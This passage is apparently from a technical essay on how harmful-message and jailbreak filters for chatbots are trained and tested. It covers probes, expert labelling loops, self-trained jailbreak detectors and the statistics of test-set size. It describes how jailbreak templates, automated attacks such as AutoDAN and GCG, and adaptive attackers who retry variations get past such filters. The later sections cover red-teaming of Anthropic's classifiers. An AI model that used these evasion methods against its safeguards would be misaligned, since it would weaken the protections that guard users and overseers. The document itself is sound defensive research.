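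GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in four languages. It first invented pairs of situations, such as a teacher who finds a factory dumping waste into the sea and a teacher whose pupils lose interest in composting. It then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages in each pair as similar as it could. The team used a bag-of-words classifier to find words that revealed the label, such as "minor", and removed texts that depended on them. The classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data.

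The main probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, which include medical notes, social media posts about mental health and attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots. Recognising a text's source could have helped the probe in LEC's test, but not here, because each dataset contains both classes. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse. This is good evidence that a probe can transfer from synthetic text to other material.

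At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first stage, where false-positive rates of 20% to 40% might be acceptable. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

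The test was easier than real traffic because the team discarded texts that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test texts, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's standard for high stakes, although that standard is reasonable. In a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 87% of texts and one another's on 78%.

Four of the six datasets had a separate development portion, which McKenzie and colleagues used as a stand-in for deployment traffic. Continuing the probe's training on 32 of these examples raised its average AUROC, and using more examples raised it above that of the best prompted language model. They plot these gains but don't give figures. Even with 256 examples, a probe first trained on the synthetic texts did better than one trained on the 256 alone.

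Half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, and finding that many in real traffic can take much more work than labeling 32 messages. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a developer has to read about 16,000 random messages to find 16 harmful ones. Some of the gain may come from learning the peculiarities of each dataset. That is less of a problem in deployment, because a filter can safely use a peculiarity of its own traffic for as long as the peculiarity lasts.

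Wiryadi (2026) tested the same approach in Indonesian, in a five-week student project for a course run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety. Translating the test datasets without retraining the probes lowered mean AUROC from 0.905 to 0.896 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.897 to 0.887 on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The loss from moving from synthetic to real text was much larger, at 6% to 13%. The project was small, and translated texts keep their original topics, so it doesn't show how the probes would handle what Indonesian users write themselves.

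### Asking experts about the closest calls

Google's advertising business has far more unlabelled traffic than its experts could ever read. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how it chooses ads for them to label. Clickbait is their example, and the loop works as follows:

1. A language model reads a definition of clickbait and labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or harmless. Fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait, and the untrained model misses many of them.
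2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each of the two labels. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the software finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads.
4. Experts label these pairs. A random part of their labels goes into training the model and the rest into testing it.
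5. The retrained model labels the ads again, and the loop repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

Here a is the share of ads on which two judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If both judges call 40% of ads clickbait, c is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and agreeing on 90% of ads gives a kappa of 0.79. If both call 5% clickbait, c is 0.905, and agreeing on 95% of ads gives a kappa of 0.47.

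The team fine-tuned two small Gemini models on two tasks. For comparison, it trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Task | Model size | About 100,000 crowd labels | Expert labels from the loop | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (about 400 expert labels) | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
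| | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder (about 250 expert labels) | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65%. The smaller one barely improved, but it needed fewer labels, only a few hundred, to match its old score. None of the models came close to the experts, and all had stopped improving, so more rounds of the same loop would probably not have closed the gap.

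The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. In the published experiments, the number of training labels fell by a factor of 250 to 400. Even that overstates the saving in labelling work, because only about 5% of the crowd's ads were clickbait or another violation, compared with about 40% of the experts' ads. The number of labelled violations fell by a factor of 30 to 50, from about 5,000 to 160 on the easier task and 100 on the harder one. The experts also labelled 150 to 250 ads for testing, and they worked in pairs. If every ad received two opinions, the easier task took about 1,300 expert judgements. The post doesn't compare the cost of an expert's judgement with a crowd worker's.

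The ratio also combines two changes, better labels and better-chosen ads. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' own kappa is above about 0.8, so label quality matters. Having the experts label 400 random ads would have shown how much the choice of ads added, but the team reports no such test.

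Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *LAUD* (2025) found that actively chosen labels beat random ones, but its task was sorting product names into categories such as coffee and tea. A Hacker News commenter discussing Google's post reported that random selection did better in a text classification study they had run with a colleague, once they had equalised the experimental settings. A forum comment is weak evidence, but it is a reason to include random selection as a baseline.

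The test ads also came from the loop, so the scores measure performance on borderline ads. They don't show how often either version of the model would be wrong on ordinary ads, most of which are much easier.

### When a close call is worth many random labels

Choosing which ads to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rank ads correctly, so that every ad above some unknown cut-off is clickbait. An expert first labels an ad that scored 0.5. If it is not clickbait, the cut-off must be higher, and the next ad to label is at 0.75. Each label halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so ten labels narrow it to 1/1,024. Random labels mostly fall far from the cut-off, where the answer is already clear. After n random labels the remaining range averages about 2/n, so reaching the same precision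 takes about 2,000 labels.

The savings are smaller in practice because a real boundary involves many features at once and experts disagree about ads close to it. The case also assumes that the model ranks every ad correctly, which is no longer true when a new kind of harm appears.

Suppose a new scam appears in one ad in 1,000 and the model gives each of those ads a score near 0. The halving method will never select one for labeling, however many labels the developer buys. A random sample of 3,000 ads has a 95% chance of including at least one.

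Google's loop can miss harmful ads in a similar way. It sends an ad to the experts only if the model has given a very similar ad the opposite label. If the model confidently labels every version of a scam harmless, those ads form no pairs with opposite labels, and the experts never see them. The test score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the test ads come from the same kind of pairs. A developer therefore needs to spend part of the labelling budget on random traffic, even though most of it will turn out to be harmless.

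A filter can adapt quickly to a new kind of violation or attack, but only after somebody has found the first examples. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant examples and puts them in a language model's prompt, which lets Google act on new kinds of violation within days. Anthropic's Rapid Response method starts from one observed attack.

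### Jailbreaks that change from month to month

Labels from real traffic also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts are real ones from WildChat, but most of the jailbreaks simulate traffic. For each day, the team drew ten jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and added a different harmful request to each. About 900 more jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

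The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of data and tested it on the following months. At a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks without retraining and 0.3% with weekly retraining.

The weekly retraining used no new human labels. The current detector labelled each week's prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct, a method called self-training. Training on the true labels instead gave the same miss rate of 0.3%. The self-trained system's only human labels came from the first month, and Piet and colleagues don't say how many there were. If the prompts were spread evenly over the ten months, there would have been about 2,400, including about 400 jailbreaks. That excludes the labels needed to set the threshold and measure the miss rate.

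Self-training worked much less well in other versions of the experiment. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Human labels at the start | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, all weights trained | One month | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3B, all weights trained | One week | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
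| TinyLlama, a third of the size | One month | 6.5 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3B, only a final classifier trained | One month | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

The detector in the last row is the closest to a probe, because its language model stays fixed. Self-training made that detector slightly worse, while true labels from current traffic cut its misses to 0.1%, the lowest figure in the table. Operators who use probes therefore shouldn't count on self-training to replace new human labels. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

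The best retraining schedule depends on how many human labels the detector starts with. With a month of labels, retraining monthly did as well as retraining weekly in tests on the final month. With only a week of them, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a 0.1% false-positive rate. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly, 4.4% when retrained monthly and 4.5% when retrained every two months, which was no better than never retraining. When retrained on true labels instead of its own, it missed at most 0.4% on any of these schedules.

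To save computing, the team also tried retraining on only the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least certain about. Misses at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly above the 2.0% for no retraining. Selecting cases near the boundary helped Google because experts corrected the model's mistakes there. Self-training repeats those mistakes, and a detector's own labels are least reliable where it is least certain, so these cases are worth selecting only if someone with better judgement labels them.

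The task may also have been unusually easy for self-training. The website supplied only 76 templates for about 3,000 jailbreaks, so each appeared about 40 times on average. A detector that recognised a new template in its first week could label it correctly, learn it and catch the later copies. Nearly all the jailbreaks also came from different sources than the harmless prompts, so the detector could use the usual shortcut of telling the sources apart. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Attackers who knew about it could change their methods faster than the templates changed in 2023.

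### Attacks that no detector has labelled

Self-training depends on the detector recognising most new attacks when they first appear. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two kinds of attack missing from the dataset, AutoDAN and GCG, in which software searches for text that makes a model comply. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. Self-training would add the attacks it missed to the next training set as harmless examples.

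The team therefore built a second detector, called active monitoring, that needs no labelled jailbreaks. It looks at prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool has flagged. A language model separates the harmful request from the surrounding text, and the system puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into that text. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak. The detector caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks that had drawn harmful answers.

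Active monitoring works better as a source of labels than as a filter, since it acts only after the model has answered. Analysts can check what it flags and add confirmed attacks to the training set. But its false-positive rate is about 1%, so on a busy service they would also have to sort through many false alarms.

It also starts from answers that an existing moderation tool already flags as harmful, so it can find new ways of asking for a known kind of harm but would miss kinds that the tool doesn't detect. Random samples and user reports can reveal those cases if reviewers see enough context. For example, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) at Google study ads that become offensive only beside a particular search query. A reviewer who saw such an ad without the query would label it harmless.

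## How many labels it takes to test a filter

Developers need a set of labels separate from the training data to show that a filter works, and standard formulas give the size of that set. For example, a hypothetical chatbot service receives a million messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The operator wants a filter that catches 95% of harmful messages and flags at most 0.1% of harmless ones, the rate to which Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers on WildChat.

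### False alarms on harmless messages

If the filter's true false-positive rate is π, the chance that it flags none of n randomly chosen harmless messages is (1 − π)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to find how common a side effect could be when no patient in a small trial has had it. They set the chance equal to α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

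(1 − π)^n = α, so n = log α / log(1 − π)

For a false-alarm rate of π = 0.001, n is log 0.05 / log 0.999, which rounds up to 2,995. If a filter raises no false alarms on 2,995 harmless messages, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%.

A filter that barely meets the target will nearly always fail this test. Even a filter with half the permitted false-alarm rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 messages without a false alarm.

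Passing the test puts a ceiling on the rate but doesn't measure it. A measured rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a margin of one fifth of p, the operator needs

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

which is about 96,000 messages when p is 0.001. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, give the same figure, and about 384,000 for a margin of one tenth. What matters is the number of errors in the sample, here about 96 false alarms. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, arrived at a similar rule for handwriting recognition. They recommended at least 10,000 independent characters for an error rate of about 1%, or 100 expected errors.

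The operator can run the filter on a random 96,000 messages from live traffic and have reviewers label only the 105 or so that it flags. This works because 99.99% of live messages are harmless, so the sample will contain about ten harmful ones, too few to affect the result.

### Finding enough harmful messages

Recall is much harder to measure. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a formula that medical researchers use for sensitivity, their name for recall. If S is the expected recall and L the margin, the number of harmful examples is

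n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / L²

Measuring a recall of 95% to within two points takes about 456 harmful messages (3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0004). If one message in 10,000 is harmful, an operator sampling at random would have to label about 4.6 million messages to find that many (456 / 0.0001). A reviewer who labelled 1,000 a day would need more than 4,500 days.

Checking only flagged messages isn't enough to measure recall, because the harmful messages the filter misses are among those it didn't flag. In a million messages, the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and leaves five among the 998,905 it doesn't flag. Even if the operator knew the filter had caught exactly 95, estimating the number missed precisely enough to measure recall to within two percentage points would take about 4.3 million labels.

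A measured recall of 95% with a margin of two points also doesn't prove that the filter meets its target, since the true value could be 93%. A test based on the zero-event formula needs fewer labels. If the filter catches all of 59 randomly chosen attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%. But a filter with a true recall of 97% would pass that test only 17% of the time.

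Hired testers could write 456 attacks in a few days, but the result would apply to the kinds of attacks testers write, which may differ from those in the traffic.

### Sampling where misses are likely

Stratified sampling reduces the work without abandoning real traffic. The operator uses another classifier to sort the unflagged messages into groups by how suspicious they look, then labels a random sample from each group. If group h has N_h of the N messages and a share p_h of its sample is harmful, the estimate for all of them is

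p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

Suppose that in the invented service, the 10,000 most suspicious messages in each million contain four of the five misses. If the operator divides its labels between those messages and the rest in the best way, it needs about 1.2 million labels instead of 4.3 million.

| Unflagged messages | Number per million | Misses among them | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 10,000 | 4 | 207,000 |
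| All others | 988,905 | 1 | 1,030,000 |

Most of the labels go to the group with one miss, because that miss could be anywhere among nearly a million messages. The savings were also moderate on real data, where Wei and colleagues needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling would have to estimate how common personal attacks were in six Reddit communities.

The estimate is unbiased even if the sorting classifier is poor, as long as people label random messages from every group and the operator weights the groups by size. Breaking either condition can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the operator labels equal numbers of messages from the two groups and pools them without weights. About 0.02% of the pooled sample is harmful, so the operator would estimate 200 misses per million messages and a recall of 32%.

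The opposite error comes from labelling only the suspicious group. The operator then finds four misses per million and estimates a recall of 96%. If the sorting classifier overlooks the same kinds of harmful messages as the filter, the other group might contain another 45 misses per million, and recall would be 66%. A sample of 100,000 messages from that group would be too small to confirm the 96% estimate. Even if the sample contained no misses, the group could still have about 30 per million, which would put recall at 74%.

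A platform can also give each item its own chance of selection instead of forming groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Items with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, and each sampled item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Sampling this way raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

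But unequal weights make the estimate less stable. Pinterest tracks this with an effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa², where a is an item's weight. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the estimate is about as stable as one from four equally weighted items.

Even a very large platform may find too few of the rarest violations to estimate their rate. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on how the company measures violations on Facebook and Instagram, explains that this happens often and that the company then publishes only an upper limit.

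### What a flag is worth

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The invented filter flags 95 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones a day, so its precision is 95/1,095, or about 9%. Measuring this with a margin of error of two percentage points takes only about 760 labels on randomly chosen flags, and the filter produces more flags than that every day.

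An operator who blocks every flagged message will block more than ten harmless messages for each harmful one. That may be tolerable when a refusal is only a minor inconvenience to the user, since the filter blocks only one harmless message in 1,000. But suspending an account after a single flag would be a mistake about 91% of the time.

Human review is possible at this volume but expensive. At two minutes each, reviewers would spend a combined 36 hours or so a day reading flagged messages, most of them harmless.

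A second-stage classifier has an easier task than the filter because one in 11 or 12 of the messages it receives is harmful. Suppose it keeps 90% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 63%, but the whole system's recall falls to about 86%. The 5% has to be measured on messages that the first stage flagged, since the second classifier is more likely to misclassify text that the first one misclassified.

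Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, shows none of this. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate on the invented service. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that these should be precision and recall. They built a keyword filter for toxic comments that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

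### Attacks that share a template

The calculations so far assume that examples are independent. In attack collections they often aren't, because a developer can paste many requests into one jailbreak template. A filter will catch most of the resulting attacks if it recognises the template, and may miss most of them if it doesn't.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for test questions that come in groups. It adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of scores from the same group. If each group has m examples and the scores of any two have a correlation of ρ, these terms multiply the variance by

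1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by it gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 456 attacks come from 20 templates, so that m is 22.8, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 21.8 × 0.5 = 11.9, which leaves about 38 effective examples. The margin on recall grows from two points to about seven. The operator needs new templates to narrow the margin much, because writing more attacks with the same 20 can't raise the effective number above 20/0.5, or 40.

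The assumed value of 0.5 is within the range seen in other tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times as large. If all the groups were the same size, that would imply a correlation of about 0.54. For a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, the same calculation gives about 0.28.

Harmless messages can also come in groups, for instance when one user sends many similar ones. If the 2,995 messages came from 300 users and ρ were 0.5, they would count as only about 545 independent ones, and zero false alarms would show only that the rate is below 0.55%. We can't estimate ρ from a test with no false alarms, because every message gets the same result. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, in which children had repeated dental treatments,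 therefore calculated the upper limit on the adverse event rate for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

### Three public benchmarks as test sets

The table applies these formulas to three common benchmarks, on the generous assumption that all their examples are independent.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests | Margin at 95% recall | Harmless requests | Ceiling on false-positive rate after zero false alarms |
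|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.9 points | none | – |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.1 points | none | – |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 4.3 points | 100 | 3% |

AdvBench and HarmBench are about large enough to measure recall to within two points. But Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. At that threshold, 16% of HarmBench's requests were duplicates. These shares don't give ρ directly, but if AdvBench consisted of groups of five with ρ = 0.5, it would be worth about 173 independent requests and would measure recall to within 3.2 points.

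Combining the three benchmarks adds less than their sizes suggest because they share requests. According to *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 of its 100 harmful requests come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition whose data HarmBench absorbed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests match the topics of the harmful ones, so they are a demanding test of false alarms. But establishing a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would take about 30 times as many, and a filter's rate on these requests would be a poor guide to its rate on ordinary traffic.

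### Training labels and test labels

None of these formulas includes the number of training labels, so a method that trains a filter on fewer labels doesn't reduce the number needed to test it. Measuring a recall of 95% to within two points takes 456 attacks, whether the filter is a probe trained on 15 labels or a guard model trained on a million. Sawtell and colleagues used 1,700 examples to test a probe they had trained on 15.

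If a developer uses the 456 attacks to choose a layer or a threshold, an unbiased estimate of recall requires new attacks. Choosing the threshold also takes many harmless messages. In a sample of 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a single message, so chance largely determines the threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that the best threshold differs between datasets, so the sample should also come from the filter's own traffic.

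A public test set can become less reliable in the same way when many developers tune their filters to it. To reduce this risk, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps its attacks secret.

Comparing two filters takes fewer labels than measuring each separately, provided both classify the same messages. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the filters' scores on each example, because some attacks are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. If each filter has a margin of two points on 456 attacks and their scores correlate at 0.5, the margin on the difference is 2.0 points. With separate sets of attacks it would be 2.8, and reducing that to 2.0 would take twice as many labels.

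### Errors in the labels

A very low false-positive rate can't be measured reliably if the labels contain more errors than the filter makes. Suppose one in 1,000 messages labelled harmless is really harmful. A perfect filter would flag all of those, so its measured false-positive rate would be 0.1%, and it would fail the 2,995-message test 95% of the time.

Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula. If reviewers label a share θ_L of messages harmful, recognise a share r of the truly harmful ones and wrongly label a share f of the harmless ones, the true share is

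θ = (θ_L − f) / (r − f)

Suppose reviewers of the invented filter's flags recognise every harmful message but also label 5% of the harmless ones harmful. They would label 145 of the 1,095 flagged messages harmful, for an apparent precision of 13%. Applying the formula gives (0.132 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 9%, which is the true precision.

The correction is much less useful for random traffic. If reviewers label 1% of harmless messages as harmful, about 1% of all messages will appear harmful when only 0.01% are. The operator would have to subtract two nearly equal numbers, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in f, the rate at which reviewers mislabel harmless messages, could double the answer or reduce it to zero.

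Extra reviewers can reduce mistakes. Meta sometimes has two people check a sample and a third settle disagreements. If each person mislabels 1% of harmless messages and their mistakes are independent, the majority mislabels about 0.03% of them. But people often make the same mistake on an ambiguous message, and extra reviewers then help much less.

### Attackers who adapt

Every calculation above assumes that future messages come from the same source as the test sample. An attacker can break that assumption by sending variations of a message until one gets through. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of evading the invented filter, the attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one message through in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59. The attacker could then reuse the successful version, on which the filter's recall might be close to zero.

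A larger random sample wouldn't fix this. An attack that nobody has tried yet isn't in current traffic, so even labelling every message from the past year would reveal nothing about it. *When Benchmarks Lie* makes the same distinction about its leave-one-dataset-out test, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks.

Developers can instead pay people to attack the filter and record how much effort a success takes. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's system with a probe as its first stage, testers found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to discover. Such figures depend on who is attacking. In the earlier system with two fine-tuned stages, testers in the company's bounty programme found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, but experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable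 effort, found jailbreaks that worked across the questions.
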